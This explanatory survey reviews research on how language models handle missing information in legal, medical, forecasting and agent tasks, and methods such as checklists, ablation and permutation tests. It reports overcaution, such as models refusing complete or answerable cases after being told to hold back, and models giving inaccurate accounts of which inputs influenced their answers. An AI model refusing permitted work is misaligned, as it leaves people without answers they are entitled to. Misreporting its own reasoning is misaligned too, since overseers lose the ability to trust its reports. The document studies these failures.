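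The 15% figure measures how the models respond to an ordinary request for a decision, not whether they are able to notice the gaps. The standard prompt asked for a "clear determination" in one paragraph and did not list "inconclusive" as an acceptable answer. When the researchers added that option and told the models to use it whenever critical information was missing, GPT 5.2's score on incomplete cases rose from 30% to 90%. Still, an official could realistically type a request like the standard prompt, and this is probably common.

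### The checklist method

The researchers also built a procedure called SPEC, short for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It prevents the model from giving a verdict until it has compared the file with a list of what the law requires. It works in five steps:

1. The system copies every relevant passage from the statutes, the official guide and the case law, word for word and without drawing any conclusions.
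2. A model turns these passages into a checklist of legal requirements, factors to consider, and principles from earlier cases. It doesn't look at whether the file meets them.
3. A second call to the model compares each item with the file. It marks the item as satisfied and quotes the supporting passage, or marks it as unaddressed. It then decides whether each unaddressed item is a critical gap or has no bearing on the case.
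4. A third call acts as a supervisor. It can reject an item marked as satisfied, or find that an apparently missing fact follows from others in the file.
5. If no critical gap remains, the system gives a verdict. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists the facts that somebody needs to find out.

If $R$ is the set of requirements and $F$ the facts in the file, the gaps are

$$G = \{\, r \in R : F \text{ does not satisfy } r \,\}$$

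and the system decides only when $G$ contains nothing critical. Some rules keep it from finding gaps everywhere. It accepts a stated fact unless another stated fact contradicts it, and doesn't ask for proof. But it may not infer from silence that something didn't happen, and if the worker and the employer disagree on the deciding point, that counts as a gap. In the pay-cut case, the objection would be an unaddressed legal requirement, so the system should ask about it.

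Running on Sonnet 4.5, the method reached 89% accuracy on both complete and incomplete cases. When the researchers merged the separate supervisor's work with the fact-checking step, accuracy on incomplete cases fell to 70%.

### Why telling a model to hold back can go wrong

Simple instructions made GPT 5.2 much better at incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell from 85% to 68%. More elaborate prompts strengthened both effects. With an instruction to look for gaps combined with Tree-of-Thoughts, a technique in which the model explores several lines of reasoning, GPT 5.2 scored 96% on incomplete cases and 53% on complete ones. It either declined to decide the remaining complete cases or got them wrong, even though it had enough information to settle them.

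This is probably because every file lacks some information. The official guide lists many factors that matter only in some cases, so a model told to withhold a verdict when information is missing can always find a missing fact. It has to work out all at once which facts the law requires, whether the file contains them, and what verdict follows. The checklist method separates these tasks and includes a step for deciding whether a gap matters.

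This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to the simpler prompts because it uses different models. The Tree-of-Thoughts result came from GPT 5.2, while the checklist's main result came from Sonnet 4.5, which had not become overcautious under simple instructions. GPT 5.2 was also more cautious on complete cases with the checklist. The best evidence for the checklist comes from Sonnet 4.5 alone, where switching from simple instructions to the checklist raised the score on incomplete cases from 44% to 89% and lowered the score on complete ones by one percentage point.

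Overcaution also appears in medicine. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 models on questions about written reports on X-rays and other scans. Adding one example of an unanswerable question to the prompt led to 272 new refusals on questions that the reports did answer. The models had previously answered reasonably well in 76% of those cases. The example made them refuse more often but not much better at choosing when to refuse.

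How much overcaution matters depends on how many files are incomplete. The Stanford researchers cite another study in which officials sought more facts in 87% of claims. If 87% of cases were incomplete, and the accuracies in the table held, GPT 5.2 with simple instructions would get

$$0.87 \times 0.90 + 0.13 \times 0.68 \approx 0.87$$

of them right, almost as many as the checklist's 89%. The gap on the test set was 9 points. But overall accuracy treats a needless delay and a wrongful denial as equally bad, and an agency might not. The researchers also made their incomplete cases by cleanly removing facts. Real files are vaguer and more contradictory, and nobody has yet shown that the method handles them equally well.

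### Naming the missing fact

An answer of "inconclusive" is of limited use to an official unless it names the right missing fact, because the official needs to know what to ask next. *InsufficiencyBench* (August 2026) measures whether models can name that fact. Its 202 items are 58 legal questions and 144 versions of them with facts missing. The items cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, and practising attorneys annotated them.

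The benchmark scores ten frontier models using recall and a measure called F2. *Recall* is the share of the missing facts that the model names, and *precision* is the share of the facts it names that really are missing and material. F2 combines the two but gives more weight to recall:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Suppose a question lacks two facts. A model that names one of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F2 of 0.56. A model that names both, along with eight irrelevant ones, has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1, and its F2 is also 0.56. Giving recall more weight makes sense in legal advice, where overlooking a fact can lose a case and an unnecessary question costs a minute.

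The median recall was 0.44, so the typical model missed more than half of the absent facts. No model had an F2 above 0.46, which is lower than the score of either model in the example. Some models added caveats to everything, and others based their answers on assumptions they had made up. No model qualified its answers to the incomplete questions while answering the complete ones directly.

### Criminal charges without the evidence

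If the facts in a criminal case don't establish the charge, the court must resolve the doubt in favour of the accused, so a gap in the evidence should still lead to a definite verdict. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PROSE*, used this rule in a study of Chinese criminal law published in November. They took 270 cases from two collections and made four versions of each. The first kept all the facts. The second left out only background and repetition, so the remaining facts still proved the charge. The third was about as long as the second but lacked support for at least one necessary element of the charge. The fourth contained only a sentence naming the accusation. A model that simply associated short descriptions with innocence would get the second version wrong.

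The researchers asked two small models, Qwen3-8B and GLM-4-9B, whether the facts established the charge. Before any correction, Qwen answered yes for 85% of the unsupported charges in one collection and 63% in the other, where GLM answered yes for 84%.

Further training did not solve this. Wang and colleagues trained the models on thousands of matched pairs that differed in one decisive fact, such as whether the defendant had acted in self-defence or was too young to be criminally responsible. Both models scored about 99% on new pairs. But on the cases with deleted evidence, the retrained Qwen accepted 94% and 97% of the unsupported charges in the two collections, more than it had before the training. It may have learned to look for a fact that excuses the defendant without learning to check whether the facts needed for guilt were there.

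The researchers' method, which edits the model's weights directly, lowered Qwen's rates to 46% and 50%, but Qwen then rejected about 14% of the charges that the evidence supported, up from less than 4%. These models are small, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest ones. They are still a good reason to test models by deleting supporting facts as well as adding contrary ones.

Small models can withhold judgement under other conditions. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the evidence for 300 claims with evidence about other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, still reached a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. The models were allowed to leave a claim undecided, and the evidence they received was about something else, which probably made it easier to notice that the relevant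 evidence was missing. Most of their verdicts were correct (27 of the 43 and 17 of the 21), perhaps because they had some prior knowledge of the claims, which they could not have of an invented scenario.

### Recognising a gap and acting on it

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) asked whether models fail to notice that a question is ambiguous or notice and answer anyway. They used 1,000 questions, 575 of which human annotators had marked as ambiguous. For example, "Who was the president?" is ambiguous because the answer depends on the year. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each question was ambiguous.

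Most models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous, but typically gave a direct answer more than 95% of the time when asked to answer them. The models that asked for clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages, though the passages didn't indicate which meaning the user intended.

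The gap is real, but these figures exaggerate it, because many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. The study was published in May 2026 but used old models: six from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, plus Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku, and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Su and Cardie suspect that training causes the gap, because human raters tend to prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, but they did not test this.

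Newer models still have the problem. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), frontier models abstained on only 18.6–41.4% of underspecified questions, although they did well on solvable ones. The researchers found that a model may recognise in its written reasoning that information is missing and still give a definite answer. Training with rewards improved both recognition and abstention, but models still recognised missing information more often than they abstained.

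*HiL Bench* tested AI agents running on GPT 5.3 Codex, GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all from early 2026. With complete information, the agents solved 75–89% of the tasks within three tries. When some information was missing and they could ask a person for it, they solved only 4–24%.

A broader collection, AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), draws on 20 datasets. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists six reasons the benchmark's questions have no proper answer: missing context, an answer nobody knows, a false premise, a matter of opinion, an unclear intention, or facts that have changed since the model's training. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length made abstention worse by an average of 24%, according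 to the summary in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). That effect may depend on how the training rewards reasoning, since *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that abstention improved when training rewarded efficient reasoning.

### Signals inside the model

If models often detect missing information without flagging it, their internal state might show that they detected it. As a model processes a question, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict from these numbers whether a question was answerable. They tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters.

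The probes separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones well. The researchers measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random unanswerable question higher than a random answerable one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes averaged 0.94–0.98 on questions from the dataset they were trained on. Probes trained on one set of maths problems with missing quantities and tested on another scored 0.77–0.97.

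With four of the smaller models, the researchers replaced the answer with a refusal whenever the probe detected missing facts. This raised the share of questions handled correctly by 15 to 21 percentage points, but a one-line instruction to abstain, without the probe, did 5 to 9 points better.

In conversations where the user revealed facts one at a time, the probe prompted the model to ask a question when it seemed to need one, and a simulated user replied. This significantly improved the final result for two models, worsened it for one, and made no clear difference for the fourth. Replacing the probe with perfect knowledge of when facts were missing raised success by at most another 8 points. Having the model restate everything the user had said before its final answer worked better than the probe for two models and slightly better for the other two. Kamiński and colleagues conclude that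 models' main weakness is how they use the reply. People who use a commercial model through its website have no access to its hidden states, so careful instructions are the practical choice for now.

### When a model guesses correctly

Some gaps do no harm, because a model can often guess what the user wants. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *What Prompts Don't Say*, using three tasks that businesses might give a model: explaining code, advising on trips, and describing products. For each task they collected 20 requirements that users might care about, such as warning travellers about the weather. They wrote prompts that stated only some of these requirements, and tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini.

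In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Lou and Shin misreport this figure as how often models silently make up omitted facts and go on to answer. The study measured how often models correctly guessed what users wanted, and did not measure how often they invented facts.

Models were best at guessing format requirements (70.7%), such as starting with a summary, since most users want much the same thing. They were much worse at guessing requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%). A missing fact about a particular case in a scenario is even harder to guess, because a model can't infer from what it knows about users in general whether one worker in Colorado objected to a pay cut.

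Correct guesses also don't always carry over between versions of a model. When Yang and colleagues switched to another version of the same model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that was easy to skim. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as the researchers added requirements to a prompt. An analyst who reuses an old scenario with a new model should at least check whether the new model makes the same assumptions about missing facts.

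## Testing which facts an answer depends on

To find out whether a model is using a fact, an analyst can remove the fact and ask again. This is called *ablation*, and it can be done with any part of the *briefing*, the facts and evidence that accompany a question. Suppose the small-company ransomware scenario mentions offline backups, and a model puts the chance that the company pays the ransom at 25%. If the answer is still 25% after the analyst deletes the mention of backups, either the model ignored them or it assumes by default that the company has them. Ablation works poorly with human experts because they can't forget a fact they have just read, whereas a model starts each new conversation without it.

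### The procedure

1. List the facts in the briefing, including figures, dates and assumptions that appear in the question itself.
2. Before running anything, write down which way each fact should move the answer, and roughly how far. Include a few details that should make no difference, such as the company's name.
3. Write one version of the briefing for each fact, with only that fact removed or changed.
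4. Put the question to the same model several times with the full briefing and several times with each version, always in a new conversation.
5. Compare each shift with the amount by which the answers vary when nothing has changed.

A long briefing may contain too many facts to test. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, faced this problem when they removed details from instructions for AI agents. They had a language model divide each instruction into pieces and score every piece from 0 to 1 on two scales: how likely its removal was to cause failure, and how easily an agent could guess it from the rest. They then ranked the pieces by

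$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality} \times (1 - \text{guessability})$$

A fact that is essential but obvious from the context gets a priority of zero. The ranking saves work, but it relies on a model's judgement of which facts matter, so it makes sense to test a few low-ranked facts as well.

The predictions in the second step make it harder to explain away a strange result. For example, deleting the backups should raise the chance of payment. If the chance falls instead, an analyst who hadn't written down a prediction could easily think of a reason why that made sense.

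Changing details that should not affect the answer is just as useful. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) asked models for advice on patients' risk of heart disease and made two kinds of change to the patients' details. Control changes, such as a new name, should not have affected the advice. Target changes, such as a cholesterol level that put the patient in a different risk group, should have altered it. If the analyst tested only target changes, a model that responds to every change would appear sensitive to evidence.

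Removing a fact and reversing it are different tests. If a briefing includes the fact that a small company has no backups, and this is already the model's default assumption about small companies, deleting the fact changes nothing. Replacing it with "the company keeps offline backups" might still halve the estimate. Deletion compares the fact with the model's default assumption, which the analyst usually doesn't know. Both tests are worth running on the facts that matter most.

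### Comparing the shift with ordinary variation

One answer from before the change and one from after it are weak evidence that the change affected the answer, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Rauba and colleagues therefore collect a set of answers to each version and apply a *permutation test*, which measures how often randomly dividing all the answers into two groups would produce a difference as large as the real one.

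Here is an invented example. Five runs with the backups in the briefing put the chance of payment at 20, 25, 25, 30 and 30%, and five runs without them give 35, 40, 40, 45 and 50%. The averages are 26% and 42%, so the shift is 16 points. If the backups made no difference, every way of dividing these ten answers into two groups of five would be equally likely. There are 252 ways, and only the actual one gives an upward shift of 16 points or more, so the probability of getting it by chance is

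$$p = \frac{1}{252} \approx 0.004$$

With more answers there are too many divisions to go through, and a computer tries a random sample of them instead.

An analyst who tests many facts will get some false alarms. If ten facts have no effect and each independent test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten facts the limit becomes 0.005, and the result for the backups just passes, but only because the analyst predicted an upward shift. Without that prediction, a downward shift of 16 points would have counted equally, and $p$ would be 0.008.

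With hundreds of runs, even a shift too small to matter, such as half a point, could be statistically significant, so the analyst should report the 16-point shift as well as the $p$-value. A fact may also have an effect even if the result isn't significant, since five runs may be too few to detect it. Rauba and colleagues found that changes were harder to detect in longer prompts, which suggests that testing one fact in a ten-page briefing takes more runs than testing one in a paragraph.

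We can't average text answers as we would percentages, so Rauba and colleagues convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measure how similar the answers are to one another, and run the permutation test on those similarities. In one experiment, they told models to answer a medical question in a particular role. With GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the four unrelated roles, such as a comedian, shifted the answers significantly in five of eight cases, and the four medical roles never did. Smaller models did not show this pattern, and all the models tested are old. The choice of similarity measure can also affect the result, so it is better to compare probabilities or verdicts directly.

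### Facts that overlap

Removing one fact at a time can miss a fact that appears twice. Suppose the briefing mentions the backups and also says that the company restored all its files within a day after a fire. Either sentence implies that the company can recover without paying. Deleting either one alone might therefore leave the answer unchanged, and the analyst could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

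*ModelLens*, a system for predicting which AI model will do best on a task, had this problem. *ModelLens* (2026) reports that a model's name and its description were each useful alone, but added less when the system already had the other. Removing one at a time obscured the overlap. The researchers revealed it with a method based on *Shapley values*, which average a fact's effect over the different sets of other facts that might accompany it. For two facts $a$ and $b$, the value of $a$ is

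$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(a) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(a,b) - v(b)\big]$$

where $v$ is the answer given the facts in brackets and $\varnothing$ means neither. If the chance of payment is 60% with neither sentence and 40% with one or both, then deleting either from the full briefing has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of −10 points.

Testing every combination of ten facts requires 1,024 briefings, and each additional fact doubles that number. It takes fewer tests to group facts that support the same conclusion, remove the whole group, and test its members separately only if the answer changes.

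### Sorting the omissions

After the runs, the analyst has to decide which facts the briefing must contain. Pu and colleagues sort omissions by what happens over repeated runs. Their agents repaired software, used online tools, and did office work in a simulated company, so the researchers could check whether each run had succeeded.

| Class | What the agent does without the information |
|---|---|
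| Outcome-critical | Fails every time |
| Divergent | Succeeds on some runs, with results that vary |
| Benign | Reaches the same correct result every time |
| New task | Reaches the same result every time, which is wrong for the original task but right for the shortened one |

The last class contains deletions that change the question. If the age range is deleted from an instruction to list all users aged 18 to 34, a list of all users is a good answer to the remaining instruction. Likewise, deleting the condition that the attackers have an AI system turns the ransomware question into a valid question about attackers without one. The researchers discarded these cases.

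The researchers produced 233 shortened instructions for the office tasks. Of these, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent, 15 benign and 18 new tasks. The figures don't measure how often a typical omission does harm, because the researchers favoured details that looked important. They also found that vague wording could be worse than deletion. Agents that read "the file" instead of a file's name often made a confident wrong assumption, whereas a missing detail was sometimes easier to notice.

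Classifying an omission correctly may take many runs. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail three runs in a row about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), which would make a divergent omission look outcome-critical.

These classes need a known correct result, which the malware question doesn't have. An analyst could instead call an omission benign if the model's answers stay within the range it gives for the full briefing. This is a weaker standard because it measures only whether the answer changes. It would fail in the Colorado pay-cut case, where the worker qualifies for benefits only if she objected to the cut. Suppose the complete file records her objection, and a model still answers "eligible" on every run after the analyst removes it. The omission would look benign, but the correct answer is now that the file doesn't settle the case. For verdicts, the analyst has to work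 out the correct answer after each deletion.

### Hiding the names of the AI systems

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz also ran an ablation on their test with hidden success rates, where the correct answers are known. They used Cybench, BountyBench and a third set of hacking tasks, CyberGym, and varied two blocks of information:

| Condition | AI agents | Set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anonymous | Anonymous |
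| Benchmark | Anonymous | Described |
| Model | Named | Anonymous |
| Full | Named and described | Described |

The simulated experts saw the other agents' success rates in all four conditions. These conditions cover every combination of the two blocks, so the design can also show whether the blocks overlap.

On Cybench, the correlation between the estimates and the true rates rose from −0.22 with no identities to 0.97 with full information. On CyberGym, it rose from −0.40 to 0.92. On BountyBench, which has separate rates for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, the correlation within each type of task rose from 0.30 to 0.71. Most of the gain came from naming the agents, while describing the tasks barely helped.

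The negative correlations look as if the models were worse than ignorant, but the design of the test can produce them. Hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores, and hiding a low score raises it. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, give the formula. If $N$ scores have an average of $\mu$, the average without score $y_j$ is

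$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{N\mu - y_j}{N-1}$$

If three agents have success rates of 10, 20 and 60%, someone who always guesses the average of the other two would say 40, 35 and 15%, giving the best agent the lowest estimate. Estimates made this way always have a correlation of exactly −1 with the true rates. Austin and colleagues trained ordinary statistical models on random data and found a milder form of the same effect, with scores well below those of pure guessing. A simulated expert that leans towards the average when it has no relevant information would therefore get a negative correlation. This effect explains part of the rise from −0.22 to 0.97, but a rise from zero would still be very large.

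The written reasons are consistent with the numbers. When everything was anonymous, one simulated expert chose 32.5% to fill a gap in the known rates, which rose in fairly regular steps. When given names and descriptions, the same expert placed GPT-4o at about 30%, below Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 at 38% and above o3-mini at 22.5%. The two estimates are almost the same, although the first is based on the spacing of the numbers and the second on the model's knowledge of AI systems, so a single plausible answer would not have shown which information the expert used.

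This is good evidence that the estimates respond to relevant information, but a model's name conveys an unusual amount of it. Given the name "GPT-4o", the estimating model can draw on whatever it has read about GPT-4o, possibly including its scores on these same tasks. Lorenz and Fritz tested for memorised scores and found that recall alone was much less accurate. Still, the ablation can't show which part of this background knowledge helped, or whether the models would use an unfamiliar fact in a briefing equally well.

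It also provides little evidence about systems that don't exist yet. The malware question describes the AI system only by the hardest task it can solve, without the name or reputation that helped most on Cybench. A closer test would replace each agent's name with a description of what it can do and check how much of the accuracy remains.

### The ransom question

Sometimes a model errs in how it combines two facts. Lorenz and Fritz found an example when they gave SaferAI's ransomware questions to two panels of five simulated experts, one running on GPT-5.1 and the other on Claude Opus 4.1.

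One question asked for the average ransom at five levels of AI ability. The worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. It asked for the average across all successful attacks, which leaves two readings. If the question means the average payment when a victim pays, the starting figure is $550,000. If it also counts the victims who pay nothing, the starting figure is

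$$0.30 \times \$550{,}000 = \$165{,}000$$

The human experts had used the first reading throughout, while four of the five simulated experts in each panel used the second. The second reading was defensible given the wording, but the risk model needed the first. The $165,000 figure already accounts for victims who don't pay, so multiplying it by a separate 30% chance of payment would count them twice and reduce the expected ransom to $49,500 per successful attack.

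In a new version of the question, Lorenz and Fritz stated that the amount was conditional on payment. All ten simulated experts then gave first-round estimates within 6% of $550,000. The table gives the medians, in thousands of dollars.

| Panel and wording | Weakest AI system | Strongest AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 550 | 750 |
| GPT-5.1, original | 180 | 220 |
| GPT-5.1, reworded | 575 | 700 |
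| Opus 4.1, original | 175 | 575 |
| Opus 4.1, reworded | 575 | 1,000 |

The new wording removed almost the whole gap for GPT-5.1. Opus 4.1's starting estimate was now about right, but its estimates still rose further than the human experts' did, which suggests a real disagreement about how much AI would help extortionists. Both the wrong starting point and the larger rise were hard to see in its original figures. Someone who compared only the estimates for the strongest system would have seen $575,000 from Opus and $750,000 from the human experts, and probably found nothing odd.

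The written reasons would have exposed the misreading in only one panel, where a GPT-5.1 expert spelled out its calculation with the 30% payment rate. The Opus experts wrote about "modest increases" and mentioned the lower starting figure only in their *reasoning traces*, the text that the model produces while working towards an answer. An analyst who collected only estimates and short explanations, or used a service that doesn't show the traces, would miss the misreading.

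Discussion made the Opus panel's estimates worse. After the first round, the panel received a summary with a lowest estimate of $170,000, an average of $254,000 and a highest of $575,000. The one expert that had read the question as intended then treated its own estimate as an outlier and cut it from $575,000 to $275,000. Its counterpart on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others had mixed the size of the ransom with the chance of payment.

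Ablation could have revealed this without any reasoning traces. Under the intended reading, the payment rate is a control, so changing it from 30% to 60% should leave the ransom at about $550,000. Under the other reading, the same change would double the starting figure to $330,000. A few runs would be enough to tell which reading the model used.

### Whether restating a question helps in general

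The ransom question is one case, but a larger study of trivia questions supports the same conclusion. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a small language model to find underspecified questions in four widely used tests, and the model flagged between 16% and 53% of the questions in each. The question in the title is one of them, since it doesn't specify the championship, the year or what counts as rich. The test's official answer is Manchester City, but GPT-4o answered Leicester City.

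A second model then rewrote the flagged questions to specify them fully. GPT-4o answered questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had rewritten, and vice versa. The researchers scored the answers by how many words they shared with the official ones.

| Test | GPT-4o, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Flash, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0% → 57.3% | 38.8% → 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | 34.6% → 51.8% | 41.2% → 50.6% |
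| TriviaQA | 75.8% → 83.6% | 76.0% → 74.4% |
| FRAMES | 24.4% → 41.6% | 37.1% → 46.5% |

Rewriting helped in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Gemini on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions that usually contain enough information already.

These gains are an upper limit, because the rewriting model had access to the official answers. Huang and colleagues checked that the new questions shared few words with those answers, but a rewritten question can reveal the answer without using its words, for instance by adding a date that fits only one club. The model that flagged the questions was also wrong on about a quarter of the questions with known labels.

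An analyst who rewrites a scenario doesn't know the answer but usually knows what they meant to ask, which was all that Lorenz and Fritz needed for the ransom question. Rewriting can clear up an ambiguity about what the analyst meant, but it can't supply a fact they never had, such as whether the company keeps backups.

### Adding later observations

Researchers can also add a fact and see whether the answer changes. Lorenz and Fritz did this with a 2019 study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise the sea level by 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. After putting the study's questions to GPT-5.1, they ran a second panel whose briefing included measurements from after 2018, which the original specialists couldn't have seen.

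The measurements, which covered 2018 to 2023 for Greenland and 2018 to 2020 for Antarctica, showed each ice sheet's contribution beyond the trend of 2000 to 2010. The excess was 0.1 mm for Greenland, 0.1 mm for West Antarctica and 0.2 mm for East Antarctica, each smaller than its margin of error, so the ice had melted at about the same rate as in 2000 to 2010.

The median estimates fell by 11 to 28%, depending on the year and the amount of warming. For 2300 with high warming, the median fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. A decrease makes sense if the model's earlier estimates assumed that melting would have sped up by now. It is much less clear that a few years of measurements with wide margins of error should lower an estimate for 2300 by 237 mm. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that the shift is the right size. They point out that it depends on the path the ice is assumed to follow between 2005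 and the target year, which the briefing doesn't specify. They present the exercise as a demonstration that a model can take new evidence into account.

Two further runs would make the result easier to interpret. Repeating the original briefing would show how much the medians vary between identical runs. The medians fell for every year and both warming scenarios, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but each simulated expert could see its own earlier answers, so one low estimate could have lowered the next. A briefing with an equally long block of irrelevant measurements would show whether the model was responding to the content or just to the presence of new data.

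### Whether a model can say which facts matter

These runs take time, and it would be much easier to ask the model which facts its answer depends on. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested this on ten models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They withheld an input, asked each model what it would answer if it had that input, and then supplied it.

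In one task, the models named a film's genres from either its poster or a summary of its plot. In the typical setting, they predicted that seeing the other input would change their answer for 9.6% of films, but it changed for 70.1%. On questions about driving scenes, with half of the car's camera views withheld, the figures were 1.8% and 28.7%. Across 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, the models predicted too little change in 78, and no answers changed in the other two.

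Part of this gap may come from asking for a single predicted answer. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to keeping its current list of genres after seeing the poster, and at most 10% to any other list. Its best single guess is the current list, so it predicts no change even though it gives a change a 70% chance. Models were also told that repeating their answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that sentence from the prompt for two models raised the rate at which they predicted a change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%.

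The researchers also had the models judge whether the available input was enough to settle the question, which avoids the first problem. When models judged it insufficient, they were usually right. On the film task, supplying the missing input changed the answer in 77.6% of these cases. But the models had given this warning in only 13.9% of the cases where the answer changed. So a model's warning that it needs more information is worth taking seriously, but the absence of a warning is little evidence that it has enough. Javadov and colleagues mostly ran the models without extended reasoning, and a missing poster is a much bigger gap than a missing sentence, so the exact rates may not apply to written scenarios.

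Studies of text report similar results. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B was given several documents and asked which one would change its decision most if removed. It picked the right document on only 26% of 200 questions. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) reports that Qwen models called 31–80% of influential words irrelevant, and Gemma models 11–46%.

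In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), removing the factor that best explained a model's past choices changed its decision in 59.2% of 314 cases, compared with 36.0% for removing the factor the model named. The models' explanations therefore gave some information about what their decisions depended on, but their past choices were a better guide.

*Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven frontier models in October with a procedure similar to the one above. A user suggested an answer to a trivia question, and the model had to say whether it had relied on the suggestion. The researchers then asked the question four more times without the suggestion. If the model had originally given the suggested answer, they counted the suggestion as influential when the model repeated that answer at most once in the four reruns, and as not influential when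 it did so at least three times.

Each model's score was the average of how often it acknowledged a suggestion that had influenced its answer and how often it correctly denied relying on one that hadn't. Random guessing scores 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged at most 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also reported relying on 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

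Zhou and colleagues raised the scores of four small open models to 0.85–0.90 by training them on the results of such reruns. A model trained to mention the influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 there but only 0.50 in its final answer. Similarly, the Opus experts on the ransom question had shown their starting figure only in their reasoning traces. Even for the improved models, the researchers recommend rerunning the question without each piece of information in turn when the stakes are high.

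Asking a model is still an easy way to find facts to test, but its list needs checking against another source, such as a comparison of several of the model's own answers. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) define a *crux* as a question on which a model's repeated forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. They asked models to name the cruxes in advance, then compared pairs of forecasts to find the actual cruxes.

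For 59 basketball games, the researchers grouped similar cruxes and counted the groups that contained both predicted and real ones. Only 13.4% of groups contained both, compared with 39.2% when the labels were shuffled at random. For one game, the model predicted that free throws would be a crux, but its forecasts differed over how often one team had forced turnovers. Identifying cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than asking the model in advance, but still missed many. Most of the models were small, and the study gave trivial and decisive cruxes equal weight.

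Comparing forecasts identifies different facts than ablation does. If the briefing mentions backups, every run will probably accept that they exist, so they won't be a crux even if they halve the estimate. But if the briefing omits them and only half the runs assume the company has backups, the comparison reveals the missing fact. The analyst can then check and add the answer to the briefing.

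## Repeated runs, reworded questions and different models

Answers about the same facts can differ when an analyst reruns the prompt, rewords it or uses another model. Repeated runs differ because a model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and most of this variation disappears at a temperature of 0.

### Measuring each source separately

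*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) describes a simple way to separate variation between runs, wordings and models. The researchers asked a model a question ten times in identical words and took the standard deviation of the answers. They then asked the question in 30 different wordings at temperature 0 and took the standard deviation again. Finally, they averaged each model's answers and measured the spread between models. If a model gave fewer than two usable answers, they left its run-to-run figure blank, since a zero would have made refusal look like perfect stability.

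An analyst who will use the model at a higher temperature can instead run each wording several times and compare the averages. Some of the difference between those averages is still chance. With $n$ runs per wording,

$$s^2_{\text{observed}} = s^2_{\text{wording}} + \frac{s^2_{\text{runs}}}{n}$$

Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points and wording has a true effect of 1.5 points. With four runs per wording, the averages will differ by about 2.5 points. With one run per wording, the answers will differ by about 4.3 points. Nearly all of that difference is due to chance, but the analyst could easily attribute it to the wording.

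How much each source matters depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that, in creative writing, the prompt explained 36% of the variance in the originality of answers but only 4% of the variance in the number of ideas, while repeated runs explained 11% and 34% respectively. Using more runs and more wordings reduces these two kinds of variation, but running one model more times doesn't show how another would answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how the result changes with the model and the temperature, alongside the main estimate.

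### One question put to 241 models

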